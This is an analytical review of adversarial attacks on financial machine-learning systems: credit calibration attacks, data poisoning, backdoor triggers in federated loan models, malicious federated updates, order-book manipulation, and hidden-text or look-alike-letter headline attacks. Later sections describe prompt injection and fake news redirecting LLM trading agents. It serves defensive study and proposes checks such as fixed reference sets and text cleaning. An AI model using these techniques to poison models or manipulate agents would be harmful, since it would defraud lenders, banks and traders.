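The costs are harder to set for loans. In *Cost-Sensitive Evaluation for Binary Classifiers* (2025), the cost of a missed default is proportional to the customer's credit line. The cost of rejecting a good customer is the lost profit, adjusted for the lender's expected gain or loss from lending the money to someone else.

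### Calibration and loss

*To do or not to do* (2021) points out that the threshold rule works only if the model's scores are well-calibrated probabilities. For example, about 8% of the payments it scores at 0.08 should turn out to be fraudulent.

Expected calibration error measures how far a model's predicted probabilities are from the actual rates. The tester groups cases by predicted probability, finds the gap between the average prediction and the actual rate in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. Suppose a model predicts a 5% default rate for 800 loans and a 20% rate for another 200. If 40 of the 800 default, the gap in that group is zero. If 60 of the 200 default, the actual rate is 30% and the gap is 0.10. The calibration error is then 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.02. It would also be 0.02 if only 20 of the 200 had defaulted, although a lender would much rather overestimate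 its losses than underestimate them.

An attacker can damage a model's calibration without changing its accuracy. In *Calibration Attacks*, Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024) did this to image classifiers by changing their confidence but not their predicted labels. They also showed that the calibration error of a classifier with K classes and accuracy q can reach 1 − q/K in the worst case, which is 0.55 for a two-class model that is right 90% of the time. Their experiments do not show how easily an attacker could do this with loan records, but the payment that moves from 0.08 to 0.04 is a small example of the same effect.

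Expected loss turns a probability of default into money:

expected loss = probability of default × loss given default × exposure at default

Exposure is the amount the borrower owes at the time of default, and loss given default is the share of it that the lender never recovers. A $10,000 loan with a 2% chance of default and a 40% loss given default has an expected loss of 0.02 × 0.40 × $10,000 = $80.

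Value at risk and expected shortfall describe losses in bad years. Suppose a bank simulates 100 possible years and sorts the losses from smallest to largest. The 95% value at risk is the 95th loss, say $1 million, and the bank loses more than that in only five of the years. The 95% expected shortfall is the average loss in those five years. If the five losses are $2 million, $2 million, $3 million, $3 million and $10 million, the expected shortfall is $4 million. If an attack raised the largest loss to $30 million, expected shortfall would double to $8 million, but value at risk would not change.

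### Baviskar's credit experiment

In December 2025, Baviskar applied all of these measures to a small neural network with two hidden layers, trained on credit-default data. The attacks were FGSM and PGD, with a budget of 0.05 standard deviations per feature.

| Measure | No attack | FGSM | PGD | Change under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.735 | 0.658 | 0.658 | −10.5% |
| Accuracy | 81.3% | 75.6% | 74.3% | −7.0 points |
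| Calibration error | 0.045 | 0.065 | 0.081 | +78% |
| Expected loss | 15,071 | 15,833 | 15,841 | +5.1% |
| 95% value at risk | 37,376 | 37,912 | 38,141 | +2.0% |
| 95% expected shortfall | 53,814 | 54,029 | 54,192 | +0.7% |

The losses are in notional units. The AUC and calibration results are believable for a network with no defence. However, Baviskar calculates the 5% rise in expected loss from the model's own predicted probabilities, so it measures only how far the model's forecast moved, not what the lender would lose.

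The attack was also untargeted, meaning it pushed each record towards the wrong answer. It made defaulters look safer and good borrowers look riskier, though no applicant would try to look riskier. Good borrowers usually outnumber defaulters, which probably explains why the forecast went up.

An attack by real applicants could make the same measure fall while true losses rise. Suppose an applicant has a 30% chance of defaulting on $10,000, with a 40% loss given default. The true expected loss is $1,200. If false answers bring the predicted probability down to 5%, the formula gives $200, and the lender approves a loan it should have declined. *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* tested attacks of this kind, which only made defaulters look safer. Its logistic regression predicted 17,232 defaults on unaltered data and 15,947 under FGSM, so a loss calculated from those predictions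 would have fallen even though the same borrowers defaulted in both cases.

Testers can avoid this problem because their data include what actually happened. They can add up the losses on loans the model approved that later went bad, and compare the totals with and without the attack.

Adversarial training helped less than Baviskar suggests. It raised the AUC under PGD only from 0.658 to 0.666, about a tenth of the drop the attack had caused. AUC on unaltered data rose to 0.743, so the attack still lowered AUC by nearly 0.08. Calibration improved much more, with the error under attack falling from 0.081 to about 0.03.

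The paper does not name the dataset or give the loss given default and exposures behind its money figures, so nobody can check them. It tests only one type of model and leaves out the tree ensembles that many banks use. Its threshold formula has c_FN in the numerator instead of c_FP, which would give a threshold of 0.95 in the payment example and let nearly every fraud through. The error probably did not affect the results, because Baviskar found the cheapest threshold by trying many values. The paper has a single author and an incomplete bibliography. The experiment is useful as a list of things to measure, but a bank should not use its percentages to estimate its own losses.

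### Do explanations change first?

Baviskar also claims that a model's explanations often shift before its AUC falls, which could give a bank early warning of an attack. The explanations come from SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among the features. If the average applicant scores 0.20 and one applicant scores 0.30, SHAP might attribute +0.07 to debts, +0.05 to a missed payment and −0.02 to years in the job.

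The paper gives no figures for how far the SHAP values moved. It reports that AUC had already dropped from 0.735 to about 0.712 at a budget of 0.01, the smallest tested, so it shows no budget at which the explanations changed while AUC held steady.

Better evidence comes from cybersecurity. In *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, Rajhans and Khawarev (2026) used ZOO, a method that estimates the gradient by trying small changes, to attack an XGBoost model that detects phishing sites. Across the attack budgets, the model's accuracy averaged 98.0%, against 98.1% without an attack, but its SHAP values shifted by an average of 89% of the maximum. So explanations can change while predictions hold. But a random-search attack cut the same model's average accuracy to 36%, so the predictions held only because ZOO works badly on trees.

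Rajhans and Khawarev add that stable explanations do not guarantee stable predictions. Cosine similarity, one measure of stability, compares the overall direction of two explanations. *Beyond Detection Accuracy* (2026), a study of intrusion detection, found that it declined only moderately while the most important features changed. A bank that monitored only cosine similarity could miss such a change.

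These tests are also hard to apply in practice, because they compare the explanation of an altered record with that of the original, which a bank never sees. A bank can only compare this month's explanations with last month's, and explanations also change when honest customers change their habits. Neither Baviskar nor Rajhans and Khawarev measured how many false alarms this would cause. For now, a shift in explanations is weak evidence of an attack, but a good reason to check some cases by hand.

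### Damage at every budget

A result from a single attack budget can mislead, because damage does not grow in proportion to the budget. *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* includes a trial where attacks could change any field. For noise, the budget is the share of values changed.

| Budget | Accuracy under PGD | AUC under PGD | AUC under noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
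| 0.05 | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| 0.1 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| 0.2 | 0.74 | 0.36 | 0.66 |
| 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.07 | 0.57 |

At a budget of 0.1, the setting used in the main tests, PGD and noise look equally harmful. At 0.2, PGD pushes AUC well below 0.5, so the model usually ranks defaulters as safer than borrowers who repay. Accuracy falls by only two points between the two budgets.

Testing at a single budget can also make a defence look better than it is. After training on FGSM examples at 0.1, one network in the study had an AUC of 0.980 on attacked loans and 0.901 on unaltered ones. This is probably because the attack moves the fields by a fixed amount, and the network learned to recognise that shift as a sign of default. Tests at other budgets would show whether it had learned anything more general.

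Rajhans and Khawarev summarise each curve by averaging accuracy over budgets from zero to a maximum, and warn that these averages are comparable only when the maximum is the same. For example, if accuracy falls in a straight line from 0.9 to 0.5 as the budget rises from zero to 0.3, the average is 0.7. A tester who stopped at 0.15 would report 0.8 for the same model.

Standard deviations also mean little to a fraud manager. In *FraudBench*, Zeng and colleagues used a budget of 0.1 standard deviations and recommend that future tests add budgets in money. Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022) had already tried this on online payments in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, putting a price on changing the card type, the email domain and the device. Averaged over three models, 45% of attacks succeeded with a budget of $10, 57% with $30 and 68% with no limit.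 A successful attack earned the thief between about $10 and $125 on average, depending on the model. The prices are the team's estimates, but a bank can replace them with its own to see when an attack stops being worthwhile.

Kireev and colleagues also built a model that ignores every field the thief can change, so these attacks cannot affect it. Its accuracy was 68.5%, against 75.5% for the ordinary model. Any defence with accuracy below 68.5% is pointless, since the bank could drop those fields instead.

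### Rare large losses

Attack success rates count a $20 fraud and a $20,000 fraud equally. If one model lets through 50 altered payments of $100 and another lets through a single altered payment of $40,000, the second has a lower attack success rate but eight times the loss. *FRAUDability* (2023), which simulates attacks on bank customers, therefore also reports the amount stolen in euros and the time to detection.

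Defences can also fail to account for the money at stake. When Kireev and colleagues trained home-loan models to resist attacks up to the same cost for every applicant, one setting increased the attacker's average profit. They then trained models to give more protection to the records worth most to an attacker, and even the mildest version reduced the attacker's success rate by 40% without lowering accuracy.

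Average losses also don't show whether loans are likely to default together. Suppose a lender has 100 loans, each with a 2% chance of losing $4,000. The expected loss is $8,000. If the loans default independently, the 95% value at risk is $20,000 and the expected shortfall is about $22,000. Now suppose all 100 borrowers were approved because of the same weakness in the model, and there is a 2% chance that they all default at once. The expected loss is still $8,000. Value at risk drops to zero, because there is no loss in 98% of cases, but expected shortfall rises to $160,000.

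A lender that watched only the first two measures would think its position had stayed the same or improved. Expected shortfall shows the danger only if the simulation includes the shared weakness. Tests that alter one record at a time cannot produce the 2% figure, so someone at the bank has to estimate it and defend the estimate.

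## Corrupted training data and model updates

Because poisoning changes the model itself, it can affect decisions about customers the attacker has never dealt with.

Training data contain wrong labels even without an attack, because clerks enter wrong codes and cardholders overlook thefts. These mistakes are largely random, whereas an attacker can pick the records that do the most damage. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020), a survey, describes an experiment in which label changes chosen this way spoiled even models trained to withstand bad data. A bank cannot tell from a single record whether a wrong label is a mistake or an attack. Training does not filter out either kind of error, because deep networks do not inherently distinguish correct labels from wrong ones (*Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, 2025).

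### Labels that arrive late

A lender may learn that a loan has gone bad only months after granting it, and a bank often learns of a card fraud only when the cardholder reports it after reading a statement. Lenders and banks retrain their models before they know all of these outcomes. Suppose thieves attempt 1,000 fraudulent payments in the two weeks between trainings. The model blocks 800, and customers report another 120 before the next training. The remaining 80 are labelled as honest payments in the training data. Waiting another month would correct many of those labels, but it would also delay training the model on new kinds of fraud by a month.

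Customers' reports can be wrong too. A cardholder who disputes a purchase they made can cause a legitimate payment to be labeled as fraud. *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* (2023) lists delayed feedback among the field's main challenges and calls for attack tests that include it.

### Changed labels

Gallagher, Pitropakis and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating machine learning attacks on financial time series models*, trained a neural network on Google's daily stock price from 2006 to 2014. The network took 30 days of price changes as input and produced a buy or sell decision with a two-week horizon. The attacker ran a trading simulation on the training data, found the 10% of periods in which a clean model lost the most money, and swapped their buy and sell labels. In simulated trading on later prices, the clean model made $2,748 and the model trained on the altered labels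 lost $915, although their accuracy was nearly the same.

The clean model made a profit, and the attack reduced that profit by $3,663, or 133%. The survey by Zeng and colleagues incorrectly describes this as an increase in losses of more than 130%. The result seems to rest on a single training run for each model, and chance strongly affects such runs. Two clean versions of the network, started from different random weights, had errors of 4.95 and 2.65 on the measure used in training, while the poisoned version had 5.8. The attacker needs inside access to both the model and the data, and a trading firm could catch the attack by recalculating the labels from a second source of prices.

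Random changes to training data can also damage a model. In *Detecting and Preventing Data Poisoning Attacks on AI Models* (2025), Kure, Sarkar and colleagues flipped 5% of the labels in a set of one million insurance claims and trained a random forest on the result. Recall fell from 88% to 47% and precision from 79% to 38%.

The rarity of fraud may explain why changing so few labels could halve recall. Suppose 20,000 of the million claims are fraudulent. Flipping 5% of all labels at random relabels 1,000 fraudulent claims as honest and 49,000 honest claims as fraudulent. The model then learns what fraud looks like from 68,000 claims, of which 72% are honest. However, Kure and colleagues also describe the attack as flipping only 5% of the fraud labels. That would change just 1,000 labels in this example, and it is hard to see how that could have the same effect.

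The study's reported accuracy of 74.5% also does not fit its other results, which imply about 95%. The team appears to have flipped the labels before setting aside the test data. If so, part of the fall comes from wrong labels in the test data. According to the abstract, the team's defences restored 15–20% of accuracy on average, but the results include no test of a defence. The study supports the general point that random label errors can hurt a fraud model, but the 47% is not a reliable estimate of how much.

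### Changed features

Instead of changing labels, an attacker may alter other fields, such as the amounts or dates of past transfers. The evidence for this attack in finance is weaker than the survey suggests. The survey's main financial example is a 2016 study by Alfeld and colleagues, in which small changes to recent natural-gas prices produced false spikes and dips in a forecast. But the forecasting model was fixed and only its inputs changed, so the attack was evasion rather than corruption of training data.

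The survey's other example, a method called Sonic, attacks clustering, which sorts records into groups without labels. Altering 1% to 20% of the records disrupted the groups. Compliance teams can use clustering to find linked accounts, so a similar attack might split a money-laundering ring into several harmless-looking groups. The tests used images and text, and nobody has shown that the method works on bank accounts.

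### Frauds that the bank adds to its own data

An outsider can corrupt a bank's training data without access to its database if the bank adds the harmful records itself. *Fraud Detection Under Siege* (Paladini, Monti and colleagues, 2023) simulated this with about 476,000 transfers from an Italian bank. About 1% were frauds, nearly all of them synthetic. Malware on 30 customers' devices let the simulated attacker watch their transfers and send money in their names.

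The attacker studied each victim's habits and drafted transfers with believable times and amounts. The attacker then tested the drafts on a home-made copy of the bank's detector, lowering the amounts until the copy accepted them. If the real detector also accepted a transfer, the bank stored it as legitimate and used it to retrain the detector one or two weeks later. The attacker then tried larger sums.

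Over two months, an attacker with no knowledge of the detector stole between €42,000 and €350,000 on average, depending on the type of detector and how quickly the sums rose. Random forests limited the loss to €42,000–65,000. A linear support vector machine, a simpler model that separates fraud from honest payments with a single flat boundary, performed worst. No detector caught an attacker who knew everything about it, and such an attacker stole up to €1.03 million.

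It is unclear how much of this was due to poisoning. The attacker's transfers made up only about 0.01–0.02% of the data when the attacker did not know the detector, and retraining weekly instead of every two weeks usually made little difference. Part of the effect probably came through the victims' payment histories. The detectors compare each transfer with the customer's earlier ones, so a theft the bank has accepted can make the next, larger theft look less unusual. Paladini and colleagues did not run the same thefts against a detector that the bank never retrained, which would have helped separate these effects.

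The simulation also assumes that no customer complains. Thefts from a victim stop only after the detector flags a transfer, so 30 people can lose an average of more than €11,000 each without calling the bank. In practice, many would surely notice, and their reports would correct the labels and stop the thefts. The attacker also trained a copy of the detector on the same bank's older data, which few criminals could get. The larger sums are therefore closer to a worst case than to a forecast.

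Searching for odd records did not help much, because the thefts imitated normal transfers. *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks* (Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu, 2018) proposed finding suspicious records and relabelling them. That method assumes the attacker controls some of the labels, but here the bank assigns them.

A form of adversarial training worked better. The bank takes real transfers and replaces the payee and connection details, but keeps the amount and time. It then adds the altered transfers that its detector misses to the training data, labelled as fraud. Against attackers without full knowledge, this cut the average theft from at least €117,000 to at most €3,270 when the bank used an XGBoost detector. In one setting, though, theft rose by 32% with a detector that combined a random forest with an anomaly detector. False alarms rose by 13% to 83%, in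 detectors for which about 80% or more of alerts were already false. The method also requires training data that were clean before the attack began.

### Poisoning a little at a time

An attacker can also damage a model gradually over many rounds of training. In *Effectiveness Evaluation of Black-Box Data Poisoning Attack on Machine Learning Models*, Zhan, Zhang and Zhou (2024) added a few harmful records in each round. They report that the model misclassified 0.21% of cases after five rounds, 0.73% after ten and 30% after fifteen. The data were synthetic and had only two variables, so a bank can't use these results to predict how quickly its own models would degrade.

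A bank needs to compare each new model with a fixed baseline. Suppose it rejects a new fraud model only if its recall is more than one point below the last version's, and poisoning lowers recall by 0.8 points at each retraining. Every new version would pass, even though recall would fall by four points over five retrainings.

| Version | Recall | Change from last version | Change from original |
|---|---|---|---|
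| Original | 85.0% | – | – |
| 1 | 84.2% | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| 4 | 81.8% | −0.8 | −3.2 |
| 12 | 75.4% | −0.8 | −9.6 |

The bank approves all twelve versions because it compares each one with an already damaged model. To avoid this, it can keep a reference set of records whose true outcomes investigators have established, and store them where nobody who supplies training data can edit them. It then tests every version on those records and compares the result with the original model's. If it limited the total loss to three points, it would reject version 4.

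The labels in the reference set have to be correct, so last month's payments can't be used as they are. Missed frauds in those payments carry the label "honest", so a poisoned model's decisions to let similar frauds through would count as correct.

Even a good reference set may not give an early warning. In the experiment by Zhan and colleagues, a limit of one point on the total rise in error would have raised no alarm in the first ten rounds. The error then rose by 29 points in five rounds. At least one of those rounds must have added nearly six points, so comparing each version with the previous one would also have caught the rise. By then the training data contained ten rounds of harmful records, which going back one version would not have removed. A bank is more likely to notice the slow phase if it plots the results of all versions together and watches how scores move near the decision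 threshold.

The reference set must also contain enough frauds to detect small changes in recall. With 400 frauds and a recall of 80%, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 400) = 2 percentage points, so a one-point fall could easily be chance. Testing both models on the same frauds and counting the cases where they disagree makes smaller changes easier to detect. Fraud also changes over time, so investigators have to add new cases while keeping the old ones for comparison. Paladini and colleagues assume that experts at a bank can build a trusted dataset by hand, but they did not test how well a fixed reference set reveals slow poisoning.

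### Hidden triggers

A backdoor is a rule that a model learns from poisoned examples and applies only when a particular pattern, called the trigger, appears. For a credit model, the trigger might be a rare combination of loan purpose, amount and employer. The model treats all other applicants normally, so testing it on a reference set that lacks the trigger will not reveal the backdoor.

Zeng and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Kutbi in which small marks on a few training photographs gave an attacker nearly 100% success against a face-recognition model, with almost no change in ordinary accuracy. Help Net Security's *How data manipulation could be used to trick fraud detection algorithms* reports that, in an experiment on e-commerce fraud, complex models were more vulnerable to backdoors and simple models to attacks that made them useless for everyone.

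Evidence on loan data comes from vertical federated learning, in which institutions with different information about the same customers train a model together. A lender might have repayment records, while a shopping site has purchase records. In a 2024 study by Chen and colleagues, the partner without repayment records inferred who had defaulted from the signals exchanged during training. It then planted a trigger in its own part of the data without changing any labels. The trigger worked more than 90% of the time on two credit datasets, one of them from Lending Club, without a substantial drop in AUC.

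Testers can look for backdoors by inserting suspicious patterns into reference records and checking whether the decisions change. They cannot try every combination, so a clean result is only weak evidence that no trigger exists.

### Corrupted updates from a partner bank

In horizontal federated learning, each bank has its own customers but records the same kinds of information about them. A central server sends every bank the current model. Each bank trains it on local data and returns an update, a list of proposed changes to the model's weights. The server then averages the updates:

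new model = old model + (u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ) / n

Here uᵢ is the update from bank i, and n is the number of banks. Because the records stay private, a dishonest bank can send any update it likes.

Suppose four honest banks propose to change one weight by 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, and a fifth sends −10. The average is −1.26, so one bank has reversed the direction of the change. Robust averaging limits this influence. A trimmed mean, for example, drops the highest and lowest values before averaging. Here that leaves 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, which average about 0.87.

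Krum, another method, selects the single update closest to its neighbours. If the server expects at most f of the n banks to be dishonest, Krum adds up the squared distances from each update to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours and picks the update with the lowest total. With five banks and f = 1, it uses the two nearest neighbours. The total is 0.02 for the update of 1.0 and higher for all the others, so Krum picks 1.0.

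A careful attacker sends values that do not stand out. If the fifth bank sends 0.6 instead of −10, the trimmed mean is still 0.87, but the average of the honest updates is 0.925. The result is too low because the server drops the honest 1.1 along with the attacker's value. A small bias like this can add up if it is always in the same direction.

PoisonedFL, one of the attacks in the survey, sends false updates that push the model in the same direction in every round, and adjusts their strength according to how the shared model responds. It reduced models to random guessing on five benchmarks despite defences that included the trimmed mean. ScaleSign, an attack from 2025, copies the typical direction of honest updates and their mix of positive, negative and zero entries. In a test on small photographs, it succeeded 98% of the time against a defence that checks this mix.

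Zeng and colleagues warn that a member of a banking group could use such methods to make a shared AML model overlook one type of laundering. The scenario is plausible, but the federated attacks for which Zeng and colleagues name a dataset all used photographs, except the loan study by Chen and colleagues. An AML model has far fewer known cases to learn from, and the group members' data differ more, so attacks could succeed more or less often.

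Honest banks also send unusual updates. A bank that handles many payments by migrant workers to their families sees different patterns from a mortgage lender, and a bank hit by a new fraud should send an update unlike the others. A trimmed mean may discard that information, and Krum keeps only one bank's update. An unusual update is therefore a reason to investigate but not proof of an attack, and ScaleSign shows that malicious updates can look ordinary.

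Each bank can test the proposed shared model on its own trusted records before using it, and report recall for each type of fraud. If the model suddenly misses one type at several banks, the group can withhold the model without any bank revealing customer data. This works only if most banks report honestly and have enough examples of that fraud.

### Tracing and undoing the damage

Data provenance means recording where training data came from and who has changed it. If a supplier's records look suspect, the bank can train the model with and without them and compare the results on the reference set. Kure and colleagues cite a 2017 study in which provenance improved the detection of poisoned data, but they note that complete provenance records may not exist and that the study did not test the method on large datasets. Provenance also does little against the attack on the Italian bank, because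 every harmful record came from the bank's own payment system.

A technical guide from O'Reilly recommends removing training records that make predictions less accurate, and checking whether the model gives suspiciously favourable results to the firm's own employees and contractors. Removing harmful records requires trusted test data, and may miss an attack spread over many records that each do little harm. Checking the results for employees and contractors takes little effort and directly targets insiders who poison a model for their own benefit.

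Banks can also hold new data back until most fraud reports have arrived, and keep old versions of the model in case they need to restore one. When Paladini and colleagues simulated attackers without full knowledge, the typical detected theft was discovered 3 to 16 days after the attack began. A two-week delay would have kept only some of the earlier thefts out of training. Restoring an old model leaves the harmful records in place. Unless the bank corrects them, the next training will use them again, and they will still distort the customers' payment histories. The old model may also miss recent kinds of fraud, so the bank may need extra manual checks while it trains a clean replacement.

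### How likely is an outsider to reach the training data?

Many experiments give the attacker more access than an outsider would have. Gallagher and colleagues say their attacks require access to the network's internals, which suggests a dishonest employee or a break-in. *A Survey on Poisoning Attacks Against Supervised Machine Learning* (2022) acknowledges that label flipping may assume too powerful an attacker, but notes that the method has worked in practice. *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* says that attackers face different obstacles in fraud detection than in image recognition, and that the severity of the threat is hard to judge.

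Some ways of corrupting a model's training need no break-in, as unnoticed frauds show. Customers can file false reports, and partners in federated learning take part in training by design. Help Net Security warns that any model trained on third-party data is open to this kind of attack. That could include the model of a lender that buys data about applicants.

An outsider is therefore unlikely to edit a bank's labels directly, but can quite easily add a few wrongly labelled records. It is less clear whether those few records are enough to change the model, because the main experiment on bank fraud does not separate the effect of retraining from the effect of fooling the detector. A lack of reported cases would not be very reassuring either, since a bank that had suffered such an attack might see only a run of missed frauds.

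## Trading models that read prices and news

Trading models take much of their input from the public, as orders and news. Exchanges send new orders to every subscriber, including the firms whose models an attacker wants to mislead. However, the attacker has to pay market prices, because another trader may accept an order that the attacker placed only to mislead those models.

Some attacks on price models require a break-in. *Taking Over the Stock Market* (2020) assumes the attacker can alter the data stream that a trading program receives. Corrupting a price model's training data usually requires inside access too.

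### Spoofing, rumours and attacks on models

Spoofing means placing orders and cancelling them before they trade, to fake supply or demand. US law has banned it since 2010. False rumours can also mislead traders. In 2000, a fake press release about the US company Emulex wiped out $2.2 billion of its market value in 16 minutes. Both tactics can fool people as well as programs. An attack on a model, by contrast, exploits the way the model reads its input, and a person looking at the same screen may not be able to see it. For example, an attacker might replace the "A" in a company's name with an identical-looking Cyrillic letter.

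A false report can manipulate the market and also exploit a weakness in a trading model. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena (2026) showed language models a hoax from 2013, when hackers used the Associated Press (AP) Twitter account to report explosions at the White House and an injury to Barack Obama. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash sold in 28% of its decisions, and most of its other replies named the hack or called the report a hoax. When the tweet mentioned "the President" instead of Obama, the model sold in 96% of its decisions. If a short seller, who sells borrowed shares and profits if the price falls, posted the reworded version, the rumour could fool people, and its wording would also make a model less likely to recognise the hoax. Existing rules on market manipulation can deal with the rumour, but the trading firm would still need to fix the weakness in its model.

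### Small orders that mislead a price model

Goldblum, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning Systems for High-Frequency Trading*, attacked simple price models using only orders. They reduced each snapshot of Nasdaq order books from autumn 2019 to the average of the ten best buy and ten best sell prices, weighted by the number of shares at each price. The models read one minute of these averages and predicted whether the average would rise, fall or barely change over the next ten seconds. They were right 34–37% of the time, compared with a third for guessing.

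The attacker could add whole shares at any of the twenty prices, with at most $100,000 of orders. Suppose buyers want 1,000 shares at $8.99 and sellers offer 1,000 at $9.01, so the average is $9.00. Offering another 200 shares at $9.01 raises it by about a tenth of a cent. The attack uses the model's gradient to find a series of such nudges that changes the prediction. These are the results for a plain neural network:

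| Stock | Accuracy | Change with random orders | Change under attack | Capital for the attack | Share of the order book |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ford | 36.6% | −3.4 points | −29.3 points | $24,055 | 0.4% |
| General Electric | 36.9% | −3.2 points | −27.0 points | $23,853 | 0.4% |
| Nvidia | 35.7% | −1.3 points | −8.1 points | $49,556 | 2.4% |

Nvidia was harder to attack than Ford because its shares cost about $180 each, compared with $9 for Ford, and far fewer of them were traded. Adding even one share moved the average too much for the attacker to adjust it precisely.

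The network beat guessing by only about three points, so even the small effect of random orders erased its advantage for Ford and nearly erased it for General Electric. Goldblum and colleagues nevertheless conclude that random orders barely matter, even with a budget of over $2 million.

The attacker in these tests knows the model, the right answer and the whole minute of trading in advance. In a more realistic version, the team computed one fixed sequence of orders using their own model and past data, then used it against other models on new data. For Ford, a sequence worth 0.8% of the order book switched 40% of another network's predictions to the answer the attacker wanted, counting only predictions that had been correct and different from that answer. Nearly two-thirds of the network's predictions were excluded because they were wrong even without the attack. Some of the computed attacks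 resembled spoofing, although nobody had programmed the technique in. *Adversarial trading* (Miot, 2021) also found that trades designed to mislead models can harm some participants in a simulated market.

### Headlines that models misread

Quoting an influencer's tweet with a word or two changed can be enough to trick a stock-prediction model, according to IBM Research's *Manipulating stock prices with an adversarial tweet*. In *Adversarial News and Lost Profits*, Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov (2026) measured what such tricks might cost a trading firm. Their system combined a neural network's price forecasts with FinBERT, a language model that rates financial text as positive or negative. It read headlines from the data vendor Refinitiv and traded ten large US stocks from February 2024 to April 2025, starting with $1 million. Without an attack, it returned 19.2%, compared with 7.9% for a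 version that used only prices.

The attacker could edit the headlines about one stock on one day. In one attack, the attacker replaced letters in the company's name with Cyrillic look-alikes, and the system failed to match 99% of the edited headlines to the right stock. In the other, the attacker added the words "losses and layoffs" in web code that browsers do not display, which reversed the rating of 66% of headlines. The look-alike letters lowered the final return by 3.67 points on average, and the hidden text lowered it by 3.18. The largest drop was 17.7 points. These returns are totals for the 14 months, although Rizvani and colleagues sometimes call them annual.

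Part of the average loss may have little to do with deception. Changing one day's trade affects how much money is available for later ones, so any small change can alter the final return. An attack on Tesla headlines on 28 February 2024 caused the worst loss, yet an attack on Nvidia headlines the next day raised the final return by 4.6 points. When the team replaced FinBERT with other language models, returns without an attack ranged from 15.2% to 19.5%. The original run was near the top of that range, so almost any disturbance was likely to lower its return. Rerunning the test with random headlines removed would show how much of the loss the attack caused.

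Converting Cyrillic look-alikes back to Latin letters before matching headlines to companies completely stopped the look-alike attack, and took less than a tenth of a second per headline. An attacker could switch to other symbols, such as a vertical bar for the "l" in "Google", and replacing every vertical bar would damage genuine headlines that use it as a separator. Removing hidden text requires a program that keeps only what a reader would see. Of the four common web-scraping tools the team examined, only newspaper3k removed hidden text, and some filters miss text with a font size of zero.

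A firm could also choose a model that is less sensitive to attacks. Look-alike letters changed the return by an average of 0.5 percentage points with OpenAI's o3 and 3.9 with FinLLaMA, a model trained on financial text. Without an attack, however, FinLLaMA returned 19.5% and o3 returned 16.8%. If every change were a loss, o3 would have the higher expected return only if the chance of an attack during the 14 months were above about 80%. Cleaning the text is much cheaper than switching to o3.

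Liu, Li and colleagues, in *Semantics-Preserving Adversarial Attacks on Event-Driven Stock Prediction Models*, instead produced misleading text that is visible but reads naturally. Their method searches for words that mislead a model, then uses another language model to turn them into fluent sentences. It succeeded up to 93.4% of the time against FinBERT and cut the accuracy of one version of FinRobot, a financial agent, from 0.89 to 0.36. These figures measure wrong labels, not trading losses. Added sentences can also change what a text means. If a report of falling earnings gains a sentence about record orders, a model may be right to change its rating from negative to positive.

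### Agents that decide the trade

A trading agent can place orders directly in response to false news. In *Fake News, Real Crashes*, Wang and Saxena (2026) tested an agent built on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, with $20,000 to spend on any of 15 US stocks. Prompt injection changed 14% of its decisions, while invented news changed 62%. Two short posts, one reporting a chief executive's arrest and the other a finance chief's admission of inflated revenue, changed the decision every time for all 15 stocks. Removing a named source or a word such as "BREAKING" could cut the attack's success rate from 100% to zero, even though the claim stayed the same.

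The agent's existing plan also affected how easily it was misled. A fake panel of technical indicators changed 91% of decisions when the agent had planned to do nothing, but only 12% when it had planned to buy. A benchmark that starts every test from the same plan could therefore make an agent look much more or less robust than it is.

Selling on news of a chief executive's arrest would be reasonable if the news were true. An agent could get a perfect score on these tests by ignoring all news, but it would miss real arrests, so a fair benchmark also needs true reports written in the same style. Wang and Saxena recommend reporting attack success at a fixed rate of false alarms, which would expose an agent that rejects everything.

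*TradeTrap* (Yan, Mei and colleagues, 2025) measured returns instead of changed decisions. The team replayed one October of trading in about 100 Nasdaq stocks, with no fees and $5,000 per agent. An agent that chose its own tools earned 7.81% without news, 11.59% with real news and 5.26% when the team added fake news. An agent that followed fixed steps earned 5.83% with the fake news. It never put more than 19% of its money in one stock, while the first agent put in as much as 77%. Yan and colleagues credit this result to the fixed steps, not to any ability to spot false news. One month is too short to rank the two designs.

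Results also vary with the attack. *AutoRedTrader* (2026) presents a tool that writes false financial news and revises it based on how the agent reacts. According to *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of trading agents, 69% of the tool's fake items reached the agent's decision and 26.7% changed the trade. That test used Bitcoin data, so the gap between 26.7% and 62% does not show that one agent is safer than the other.

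### When an attack pays

A changed decision is worth something to a profit-seeking attacker only if the resulting price move brings in more than the attack costs:

expected profit = p × G − C − q × F

Here p is the chance that the attack works, G is the attacker's gain if it does, and C is the cost of changing the input and trading on the result. The chance of being caught is q, and F is the penalty.

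An attacker might target a thinly traded $100 stock whose price falls by 0.04 cents for each share sold. The attacker sells 1,000 shares short, posts a fake report and buys the shares back. Selling and buying back each move the price against the attacker by an average of 20 cents a share, so the cost C is $400. If the report makes one agent sell $16,000 of stock, or 160 shares, the price falls by 6.4 cents and the gain G is $64. The attacker loses money even if the report is certain to work.

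If 100 agents read the report and all sell the same amount, the price falls by $6.40 and G is $6,400. With a 60% chance of success, the expected profit is $3,840 − $400 = $3,440 before any penalty. A 5% chance of a $100,000 fine turns that into an expected loss of $1,560. The attack is profitable on average only if the chance of being caught is below about 3.4%.

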